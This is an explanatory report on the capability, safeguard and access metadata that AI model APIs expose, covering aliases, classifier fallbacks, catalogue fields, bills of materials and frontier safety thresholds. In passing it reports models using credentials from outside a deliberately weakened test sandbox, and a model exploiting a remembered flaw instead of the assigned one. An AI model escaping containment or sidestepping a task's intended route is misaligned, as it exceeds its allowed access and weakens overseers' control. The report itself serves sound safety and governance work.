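# Machine-readable capability and safeguard metadata in AI model APIs

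## What client software needs to know about a model

Companies that build products on large AI models commonly reach them through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format in which one program asks another for a service. The company's program sends a request over the internet to a model running on another firm's computers and receives an answer. Machine-readable capability and safeguard metadata are facts about this exchange, given in fields that software can parse. They cover how much harm the model could help cause without safeguards, which safeguards are in force, and what the company sending the request is permitted to do. Providers already publish some of these facts in such fields, but others appear only in announcements and help pages that a person has to read. This is a problem when programs act on a model's answers without human involvement.

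The *provider* is the company that runs the model and answers requests, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Client software* is the program that sends the requests and acts on the answers. An *intermediary* often sits between the two, either a cloud platform like Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, or a router or gateway that passes the traffic along and may rename things.

### One call, step by step

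Client software names a model in each request. The name may be a *model ID*, which identifies one exact version, or an *alias*, a stable name that the provider can point at different versions over time. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated release of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed ID. A fixed ID always refers to the same weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The same release can also have a different ID on an intermediary's platform. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` on Anthropic's API is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Bedrock.

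Before the model answers, safeguards may screen the request. A *safeguard* is any measure that limits misuse, including training the model to refuse, monitoring, suspending accounts, and classifiers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. If they flagged a request as involving a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Answering a declined request with another model is called a *fallback*.

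Some checks happen after a model has answered. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a monitor, introduced with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, that looks for misaligned behaviour asynchronously while an agent works. The monitor can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review, but client software may already have acted on earlier answers by then.

An API response contains the model's text and fields that describe the response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier refuses a request on Anthropic's API, the response has HTTP status 200, the standard success code, and its `stop_reason` field is set to `refusal`. A program that checks only whether the call succeeded will treat the refusal as a normal answer.

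Much of the risk comes from tools, which are operations that the client offers to the model, such as querying a database or editing a file. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It returns a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, the client's code runs the operation, and the client sends the result back in its next request to the model. This repeats until the model's response contains no tool request. Client software can therefore apply a rule to a proposed operation before running it.

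Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and one form of code execution on its own servers, and the client usually learns what ran only afterwards. The client therefore has to control these tools earlier, when it decides whether to enable them.

### Three questions behind a risk rule

A company might want a rule that a model that could help someone build a working cyberattack may read the company's source code only under strong protections, and only for the security team. To apply this rule, software has to know what the model could do, what protections applied to the call, and what the caller was approved for. The first is a fact about the model, the second about the deployment, and the third about the customer, and each has its own label.

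*Capability class* is a label for how much a model could help with a given kind of serious harm without safeguards. A model's behaviour through an API can be a very poor guide to its class. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic called Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities the strongest of any model in the world. Yet in Anthropic's evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have put the model in far too low a class. Those evaluations did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, so the result applies to users who do not try to.

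*Safeguard tier* is a label for how strong a deployment's safeguards are. Refusal counts do not measure this strength. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, most of the difference was false alarms, but a client that tracked only refusal counts could just as easily interpret the drop as weaker safeguards.

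Client software can't determine the tier from the model's name either. In June Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5 to cyberdefenders with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and to some biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, so one name would cover two different sets of safeguards. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but it lists safety classifiers among the surrounding infrastructure that can change while the ID stays the same. "Configuration" evidently does not include the classifiers, although a risk rule depends on them as much as on the model.

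*Access level* is what a particular caller has approval to do. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as being for defensive tasks such as code review and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red as being for advanced authorised work such as developing exploits and penetration testing. The effect of approval depends on the model. In late November 2026, under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, either level could reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, while on GPT-6 Astra a caller with Blue kept the standard safeguards and only Red reduced them.

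None of the three labels can stand in for another:

- Capability class does not follow from the other two, because one model can sit behind different protections for different customers, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the current pair.
- Safeguard tier does not follow from the model and the caller's approval, because an approved organisation can send one request to GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals and the next with standard safeguards, by changing a setting.
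- Access level does not follow from the model or from how it behaves, because approval belongs to the customer, and OpenAI warns that a refusal does not by itself confirm that access is missing.

### Facts before the call and facts after it

*Catalogue metadata* are facts about a model that a client can look up before it sends a request. The client also needs *response metadata*, which are facts about a particular answer and arrive with it.

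Anthropic's Models API, a lookup service for models, has a field called `allowed_fallback_models` that lists the models that may stand in for a given one. For Fable 5 these are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. As of early December 2026, the client sees the list only if it sends a particular beta header. The `model` field in the API's response names the model that produced the answer. The Models API does not show which stand-in Anthropic uses by default for each kind of refusal, so a client that accepts the default learns which model was chosen only from the response.

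Client software has to decide from the catalogue whether to send confidential source code to a model, because the code can't be taken back once it is sent. To decide whether to run a tool call that the model returns, the software also needs the response. A model or feature missing from a catalogue may still be available. For example, OpenAI notes that a model's absence from its `/models` list does not by itself mean that the caller lacks access.

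Intermediaries can hide which model a client is calling. On Azure, a customer creates a *deployment* of a model, chooses a name for it, and calls it by that name. *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name* (Zairi, January 2026) describes a deployment called `gpt-5-01` that ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Azure's older Completions API returned the full model name and version, but the newer Responses API returned only `gpt-5-01`. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design, because the deployment is the stable contract, and advised customers to keep their own record of which model each deployment uses.

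As a partial remedy, Microsoft lets software query a separate endpoint for the model version of each deployment. But if the customer has set the deployment to upgrade automatically, the version can change between the lookup and the call while the deployment name stays the same, and the Responses API output would not show the change.

### Why a list of permitted names fails

A common control is a list of permitted model names. For example, a company might have a coding agent, a program in which a model reads code and calls tools in a loop until a task is finished. One of the tools can change the production system that customers use. The company tests two models on its own code, is satisfied with the results, and lists `gemini-flash-latest` and `claude-fable-5`. Before each request, the client checks the model's name against the list. If the name matches, the client runs whatever tool calls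 the model returns.

The company has good reason to care which version handles its requests. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other systems, and counted how often each used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these are not rates for ordinary work. Still, the rates differ greatly across three consecutive versions, and a coding agent with access to production may well have credentials within reach.

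The alias is the weaker of the two entries. Google says it points its "latest" aliases to a new model with every new release of a model variation, after two weeks' notice by email. In 2026 it pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at `gemini-3-flash-preview` on 21 January and at `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May. After each change, the alias still matches the entry on the company's list, so a model that nobody there has tested can change the production system. The client software doesn't read the email that warns of the change. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias works similarly, and OpenAI updated it four times between 24 June and 24 November.

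A check that looks only at the model name in the request can let an untested model through, even when that name is a fixed ID such as `claude-fable-5`. For example, if an agent asks the model to fix a security hole, the cybersecurity classifier may decline the request, which Anthropic admits can happen with benign security work. If the client has enabled fallback, Opus 4.8 then writes the patch and the tool call that installs it. Opus 4.8 may do this well, but the company running the agent never tested it for this purpose.

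Two obvious fixes are to list only exact model IDs and to check the `model` field in the response as well. Both are worth making, and the second would have caught Opus 4.8, but neither works everywhere. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, a specific version it had released less than two months earlier, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google defines a stable model as one that *usually* doesn't change. On Azure, a customer can opt out of automatic upgrades, but the deployment then stops working when Microsoft retires the version.

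The response field is useful only if it holds the model's real name. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a team with a production agent on Google's cloud platform describes trying to find out which model the alias stood for. The catalogue lookup returned the alias with the version "default", and the response also contained only the alias. The team then sent seven identical prompts to the alias and to two known models, with randomness set to zero, and checked whether the outputs matched exactly. The alias matched `gemini-2.5-flash` on five prompts and `gemini-3-flash-preview` on four, and the team concluded that it was a third model. That inference is shaky because they report no control in which one model ran twice, and identical prompts do not always produce identical text even at that setting. The episode is better evidence that a team running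 a production agent had no better way to identify the model.

Another Google customer had the same trouble with a model name that looks specific. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, the customer reports less consistent results under settings unchanged since April and asks whether Google can swap the model without changing its name.

Even if model names were perfectly reliable, client software could use them to answer only one of the three questions, and only if someone had already worked out each model's capability class. The name `gpt-6-sol` is the same whether a request runs with standard or reduced safeguards, so client software can't use a list of names to permit requests with standard safeguards while forbidding those with reduced ones.

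A strict list also makes it harder to change models in a hurry. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, the head of information security at the password manager Dashlane, recommends infrastructure that lets a company switch models if necessary. A company that relies on a list of model names would have to add an entry under pressure or stop work. A rule based on capability class, safeguard tier and access level could admit an unlisted replacement, provided that the policy engine, which compares facts with written rules, can get those facts from the API.

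## Model metadata published today and proposals to extend it

As of early December 2026, a policy engine can get very few of those facts from an API's catalogue. The model lists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have no field for how much harm a model could help cause or how strong a deployment's safeguards are. A few fields relate to access, but most of these record whether a customer has accepted a contract. Researchers and standards groups have proposed richer formats, but most are designed for downloadable model files, which API customers never receive.

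### What Anthropic's Models API returns

A client that looks up a model on Anthropic's API gets an object with 12 fields, according to Anthropic's *Get a Model*. They include the model's ID, display name and `line` (a product family such as Opus or Sonnet); its release, deprecation and retirement dates; its current status; and the longest input and output it allows. The lookup also accepts an alias and returns the model ID behind it, so a client can check the version before calling the model. Anthropic could still move the alias between the lookup and the call.

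The largest field, `capabilities`, has 11 entries: batch processing, citations, code execution, compaction (summarising a long conversation to make room), context management, effort levels, image input, PDF input, server tools, structured outputs and thinking. Each entry is a true-or-false flag, sometimes with more flags inside it. No entry concerns harm, whether in cybersecurity, biology or any other area.

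The "capability" flags in this API therefore indicate which requests the model will accept, and have little to do with capability class. In Anthropic's *Models*, the flag for turning thinking off is false "exactly when" a request with that setting produces an error. A client can check such a flag with a single request, which would not be enough to confirm a hazard rating.

The two flags that do matter for a risk rule show whether a model can use web search and code execution on Anthropic's servers. A client can control these tools only by choosing whether to enable them. Each flag is true if the model supports at least one version of the tool, so a company that has tested one version can't tell from the flag whether the model supports that version.

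The `line` field is a poor proxy for risk. Anthropic lists Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but not Opus 4.8, among the models with safety classifiers that can decline a request. All three belong to the Opus line, so a rule based on `line` would treat them alike.

Anthropic can evidently extend the object without much trouble. An edition of Anthropic's *Models* from around June 2026 lists eight fields and nine capability entries. Anthropic has since added fields for the product line, status, and deprecation and retirement dates, as well as capability entries for compaction and server tools. These additions all help customers keep their software working, and none concerns misuse.

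According to the same edition, `created_at` may hold an "epoch value", which usually means 1 January 1970, if Anthropic doesn't know a model's release date. If a company forbids its agents to use any model in the first 30 days after release, a client that reads 1970 will calculate that the model is more than 50 years old and allow it. A hazard field would therefore need a separate value for "unknown", so that client software can *fail closed*, meaning that it refuses an action when the information needed to judge it is missing.

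The lookup can also fail with the error code `organization_on_hold`, which means that Anthropic has disabled the customer's organisation for trust and safety reasons. Organisations disabled for other reasons, such as billing, don't get this code. A customer in good standing learns nothing from the lookup about what Anthropic has approved it to do.

### What the fallback list reveals

Only one field in the object, `allowed_fallback_models`, relates to safeguards, and only indirectly. It lists the models allowed to replace this one. If the list is empty, the client can't use the `fallbacks` setting with this model as its first choice.

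Only a classifier's refusal triggers this kind of fallback, so a list with entries implies that the model has a classifier. Claude Haiku 5.5 also has classifiers, but Anthropic offers no server-side fallback for it, so its list should be empty by Anthropic's definition. A client therefore can't infer from an empty list that a model has no safeguards.

The field is more useful for planning. A client can name up to three stand-ins, all from the list, and Anthropic tries them in order. A company that has tested Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5 can name Opus 4.8 alone. If Fable 5 then declines a request, either Opus 4.8 answers or the client gets a refusal.

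Client software should periodically reread the list of permitted substitutes. The documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5, but Anthropic now also permits Opus 5.

A client that sets `fallbacks` to `default` gives up this control, because the Models API does not show Anthropic's default routing. In return, customers don't have to update a list of models when Anthropic's recommendations change. A company that must know the fallback model in advance has to name one itself or leave fallback off.

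### Other providers and intermediaries

OpenAI's catalogue has the fewest fields. OpenAI's *List models* gives five for each entry: the ID, creation time, object type (always "model"), owner and shutdown date. OpenAI recommends that client software use the shutdown date to detect upcoming removals.

The list is a weak guide to access. In its instructions for customers who have just switched on Daybreak, OpenAI warns that a model missing from the list does not by itself mean missing access. OpenAI tells them to allow up to about 15 minutes for the change and then send a direct request with an approved model ID. If the request succeeds, the caller can reach the model. A failed request does not prove that the caller lacks access, because the cause may be an old key, a wrong model name or a request that OpenAI's policy forbids, rather than missing approval.

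Google gives more detail, but none of it is about risk. Google's *Models* describes 13 fields for the Gemini API, including the model's name and version, input and output limits, supported methods and default settings for how random the output is. Google could already mention a hazard in the short free-text `description` field, but client software could not depend on the wording.

Amazon Bedrock offers models from many companies. Its *ListFoundationModels* operation returns each model's maker, input and output types, customisation options and lifecycle information. Clients can filter the list by maker or output type, but not by hazard level.

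AWS does describe safeguards elsewhere, in prose. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* explains, in a section on content restrictions, that the model comes with classifiers that block dual-use content (material with both legitimate and harmful uses) in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. AWS has therefore already published the kind of fact that a policy engine needs, but not in the list that software reads.

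Bedrock reports more about access than the other large catalogues. A separate call, described in AWS's *get_foundation_model_availability*, returns four statuses for a model: whether an agreement is in place, whether the account is authorised, whether it is entitled to the model, and whether the model is available in the region. These are mostly commercial facts. AWS's *Request access to models* explains that access to all Bedrock models is on by default for accounts with the right AWS marketplace permissions, so a positive status doesn't show that anyone has vetted the customer. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Bedrock, but the authorisation field has only two values, `AUTHORIZED` and `NOT_AUTHORIZED`, so it can't distinguish Daybreak Blue from Daybreak Red.

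Even the yes-or-no answer can be misleading. *Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock returns AccessDeniedException at runtime despite AUTHORIZED/AVAILABLE entitlement*, a customer's 2026 post on an AWS forum, reports that calls to the model failed for several hours while all four statuses were positive. The error message was that the model was not available for the account. A second customer reports the same statuses and problem. In the accepted answer, a forum member attributes the failures to a usage quota that AWS had left at zero, which is plausible, but AWS has not confirmed it there. The mistake was harmless for security because the catalogue showed more access than the customer had.

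Microsoft's model list for Azure OpenAI, part of its Foundry platform, also has a `capabilities` object, but it has almost nothing in common with the one in Anthropic's API. In a 2024 sample from Microsoft's *Models*, the object's five flags cover fine-tuning, inference, text completion, chat and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Microsoft also marks each model as a preview or generally available, and gives deprecation dates.

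OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, has the only one of these catalogues with a field explicitly about safeguards. It defines the field, `is_moderated`, as whether content moderation is applied. The true-or-false value doesn't show which kinds of content the moderation covers, whether it screens requests or answers, or how easily a user could evade it. The field is also part of an object that describes the model's top provider, and the same model may be moderated differently at another provider. A value of true is therefore not enough to satisfy a company rule that requires strong cybersecurity safeguards.

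OpenRouter's catalogue is a more interesting precedent because its model entries include rankings from Design Arena, a third-party benchmark. An independent laboratory's hazard evaluation could be published in a similar object, but it would need different rules. OpenRouter computes the rankings only among the models it lists, so a model's rank can change merely because OpenRouter adds or removes another. It also leaves the object out for models without benchmark data. If a hazard evaluation were left out in the same way, a careless client could assume that testing had found no hazards when nobody had tested the model.

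Some of OpenRouter's prices apply only under certain conditions, and it tells clients to skip any price with a condition they do not recognise. The same rule would also work well for safeguards. A client should not rely on a safeguard that has an unfamiliar condition attached, such as an exemption for a new type of customer.

Hugging Face differs from the rest because people mainly use it to download model files. Its model records have a `gated` field, which in the company's 2025 documentation could be `false`, `auto` or `manual`. With `auto`, users get access automatically after asking, and with `manual`, the model's owner reviews each request. The field is an access control that software can read, but it governs only the download. Once someone has the weights, the owner can no longer screen their requests to the model or suspend their account.

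| Catalogue | Hazard | Safeguards | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Indirect, through `allowed_fallback_models` | An error code if Anthropic has disabled the organisation on trust and safety grounds |
| OpenAI | None | None | A model's presence in the list, but absence proves nothing |
| Google Gemini | None | None | None |
| Amazon Bedrock | None | Prose on a separate page | Agreement, authorisation, entitlement and region, through a separate call |
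| Azure OpenAI | None | None | None |
| OpenRouter | None | `is_moderated`, true or false | None |
| Hugging Face | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | `gated`, for downloads |

### Bills of materials

Companies have faced a similar problem with ordinary software. A product may contain hundreds of components from other suppliers, and a customer may need to know quickly whether it includes one with a known flaw. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of those components. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security non-profit OWASP, now also cover AI models.

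The AI profile in SPDX 3.0, published in 2024, includes a field that none of the catalogues above has, `safetyRiskAssessment`, which can be set to serious, high, medium or low. Whoever writes the bill of materials fills it in when describing a release. The scale comes from European product safety rules and fits AI models badly. A model that could help a great deal with a cyberattack but hardly at all with a biological weapon gets a single rating. The field also doesn't separate a model's risk without safeguards from its risk with them. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and someone could defend giving them the same value or different ones.

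SPDX 3.0 describes packages, which are units of software that one party hands to another, so it suits downloaded models better than hosted ones. CycloneDX suits hosted models better because it has had a section for hosted services for several years, which records the service's provider, its web addresses and whether it requires a login. Since version 1.5, in 2023, it has also supported model cards, which are short documents about a model's uses and limits, with entries for known risks and how to reduce them. The card attaches to a software component and not to a service, so a record of a hosted model would have to link the two. Much of the card is also prose, which a policy engine can find but not reliably interpret.

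*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ranks the two formats in the opposite order. It compares both, field by field, with its own AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework. SPDX 3.0 overlapped strongly with AIRS on a model's identity and evaluation results, while CycloneDX 1.6 had little overlap as of October 2025. This result depends heavily on what AIRS covers, because most of its 41 fields concern the security of model files, such as whether someone has altered them or hidden malicious code in them. A format could overlap little with AIRS and still be the better one for describing a hosted service.

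AIRS relies on scans of the model where possible, though some entries, such as the licence and the model's lineage, may still depend on what the publisher reports. In a trial on a compressed version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the scanner blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code when a program loads it. It also rejected a file after the team changed one byte, because the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, no longer matched. A test for contaminated training data was much less convincing. On a sample of 30, it scored 0.646 for contaminated data and 0.512 for the control, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team treats such results as a reason to investigate further, not as certification.

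AIRS also has gaps in how it covers misuse. Its eight compulsory fields all concern the model's identity, licence or packaging. Results from jailbreak tests are optional, and no field records what the model could help someone do. The scan needs the model's files, so Anthropic could run it on Fable 5 but its customers could not. The framework also leaves out tools, agents and most aspects of deployment.

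Earlier attempts by Nathanson and colleagues are more useful to an API designer. They first wrote a long questionnaire in ten categories and found that many answers rested on publishers' statements that nobody could check. They then tried it on an internal AI platform at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, where many questions asked for information that Meta had not published or that the team could not verify. They concluded that each field could record the source of its value and the author's confidence in it, and should accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

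An API could adopt this directly. With an explicit "undisclosed" value, a client would not have to guess whether an empty hazard field means that the provider found no danger, ran no tests or chose not to say. The team also recommends separate questions for the company that trained a model and the company that deploys it. This matters on a platform like Bedrock, where Anthropic knows what its model can do but AWS may know more about how it runs there. The team warns against a single risk score for all uses because the ranking of two models can change with the task, which is also an argument against the one-word rating in SPDX.

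The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a more general standard for documenting AI models and datasets, AI 300-1. A common standard could get providers to use the same terms for the same facts. Providers would still have to include those facts in their APIs before client software could use them.

### System cards that software can read

Large providers already publish many of the relevant facts in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Most are PDFs or web pages for people to read. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the software company Red Hat, proposes cards in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each card would cover the whole system around a model, including safeguards such as filters (*guardrails*).

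The card would list the versions of the model and its guardrails, the known hazards, an estimate of how likely each one is, and the safeguard against it. Scripts would fill it in whenever a company builds or deploys the system, using records engineers already keep, such as the guardrails' configuration files and the list of open problems. The company would sign the card and publish it with the release. Client software could then download it from a public address, compare it with preset safety standards and decide whether to use the system. Of the formats discussed here, this one comes closest to what a policy engine needs, and it works for a hosted service as well as for a file.

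In their example, users discover that a health chatbot gives dangerous medical advice when they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the flaw an identifier, ASH-2025-0142, makes a filter more sensitive to such questions, changes the chatbot's standing instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which describes the fix. A hospital's software could then block the chatbot until its card reaches version 1.3.

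A version number can't show how strong a safeguard is, however, because a newer filter isn't necessarily stricter. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that a company could block a release if its guardrail version goes backwards, which would catch an accidental return to an old filter. But when blocks fell sharply between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a client could not have told from a higher version number whether the safeguards had become weaker or more accurate.

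No central body assigns identifiers to AI hazards as one does for ordinary software flaws, so each company would assign its own. The team admits that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. Two providers with the same weakness might publish it under unrelated numbers, so a client could not easily compare them.

The proposal also does not settle how much to reveal. The scripts would collect the thresholds at which filters act, but elsewhere the team advises sharing them only through trusted channels. A provider that adopted the format would have to keep two versions of the card or leave the thresholds out.

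A card's most important limit for an API is that it describes a whole release. The safeguards on a model like GPT-6 Sol can change from one request to the next, so a card could record that standard and reduced settings exist, but not which one applied to a given answer.

### Identifiers for a running system

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone who deals with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, which might include safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if the system has to be shut down. The paper compares this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s.

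This approach suits hosted services because a session exists only while the service is running. It could also distinguish two sessions with the same model under different safeguards, which neither a bill of materials nor a system card can do. The proposal is mainly meant for outsiders who encounter an AI system that someone else operates, such as a shop whose website receives an order from an agent. The same lookup would also work for the operator's own client software if the provider returned an identifier with each answer. The proposal is a general framework and does not specify which hazard ratings a record should contain or what they would mean.

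### Few proposals for the API itself

Hardly anyone has proposed specific risk fields for model APIs, either in 2026 policy papers or in drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The formats above mostly rely on a separate document that the client has to find, download and match to the model it is calling. Matching is difficult when an intermediary renames models, as Azure does with deployments.

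Providers could supply some of the missing facts through their existing services. OpenAI's customers send an API key with every catalogue lookup, each key belongs to one project, and OpenAI enables Daybreak project by project, so OpenAI could return the caller's approved level with the list of models. It would have to report which safeguards apply with each answer, because the client chooses them in each request.

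A hazard rating is technically even simpler, since it is the same for every caller and rarely changes. Anthropic could add it to the model object as it added `lifecycle` and `line`. It is harder to agree on what the rating means, so that "high" from Anthropic and "high" from OpenAI describe a similar danger.

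## Defining capability class and safeguard tier

Large AI companies already rate their models for hazards under policies called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. One common element is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

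A threshold is a natural starting point for a capability class, and OpenAI already publishes results in roughly that form. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity.

### From test scores to a threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The scores are reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which also weighs how sound the tests are. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't despite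 a high score, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's advice.

The testers try to find the most that an attacker could get out of the model. They use its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

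OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement goes into defining a capability class. One biology test for the High level has 156 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs, and Astra scored 48.4%. For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four safer tasks that need similar skills, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them. For example, it scored at most 0.45 on predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that it was difficult to set.

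In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. It also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached Critical.

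Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar process with a safety margin. The company sets an *alert threshold* below each of its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is meant to give warning if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model hits an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the level. It may then add protections, or move the alert threshold if the model is still far from the level.

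Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, doesn't commit to particular tests for whether a model has passed a threshold, because the company says it can't yet specify them in highly specific detail in advance. Anthropic publishes its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. This may well lead to better judgements than a fixed score would, but it gives outsiders less to check those judgements against.

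### What the thresholds mean

The table gives the cybersecurity and biology thresholds in these three versions, in shortened form.

| Threshold | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
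| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help when connected to equipment |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
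| Anthropic, novel weapons | None | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop and use a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked Capability Level | None | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm, short of severe |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

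Anthropic's framework has no cybersecurity threshold, even though Mythos 5 has exceptional cybersecurity abilities. The scope of the "biology" column also varies by developer. Anthropic and OpenAI combine biology with chemistry, while Google DeepMind adds radiological and nuclear threats.

### Why the labels do not fit on one scale

Translating each company's labels into a common scale from one to four can cause serious errors, because companies use the same word for different levels. "Critical" is OpenAI's top level, but Google DeepMind uses the word for its main threshold, and DeepMind's cybersecurity definition seems closer to OpenAI's High. Client software that matched the two words would treat a model that helps people carry out serious attacks the same as one that can break into well-defended systems on its own.

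The biology thresholds measure a model's help against different baselines, although they look more alike. OpenAI's High threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline assumes an attacker already had more help, so a model can meet one company's threshold but not another's even if the companies agree on what it can do.

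The assumed attackers and the size of the harm also differ. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, while Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covers events at least as bad as COVID-19.

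A label can also hide how sure the company is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, which is a weaker claim than finding that they have crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI announced the classification on 1 September. During those 25 days, an API limited to "High" and "Critical" would have had to either understate the possible risk or overstate the evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had applied its strictest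 security rules to work on Astra before the final rating. A cautious client needs to be able to receive "possibly Critical" as a value so that it can also act before a rating is final.

One company's labels can change meaning over time or between documents. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the May version revised the novel-weapons threshold. OpenAI has a second framework for legal purposes, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

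Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were once close to a single scale, because they described both models and the protections they needed. In 2024 Anthropic limited the term to protections. In 2025 it dropped a plan to define tests for each next level in advance, reasoning that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. A model can be close to one threshold and far from another.

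### A separate value for each harm

The alternative is to give each model one value for each kind of harm. OpenAI does this in its system cards. It treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but finds them below High in AI self-improvement.

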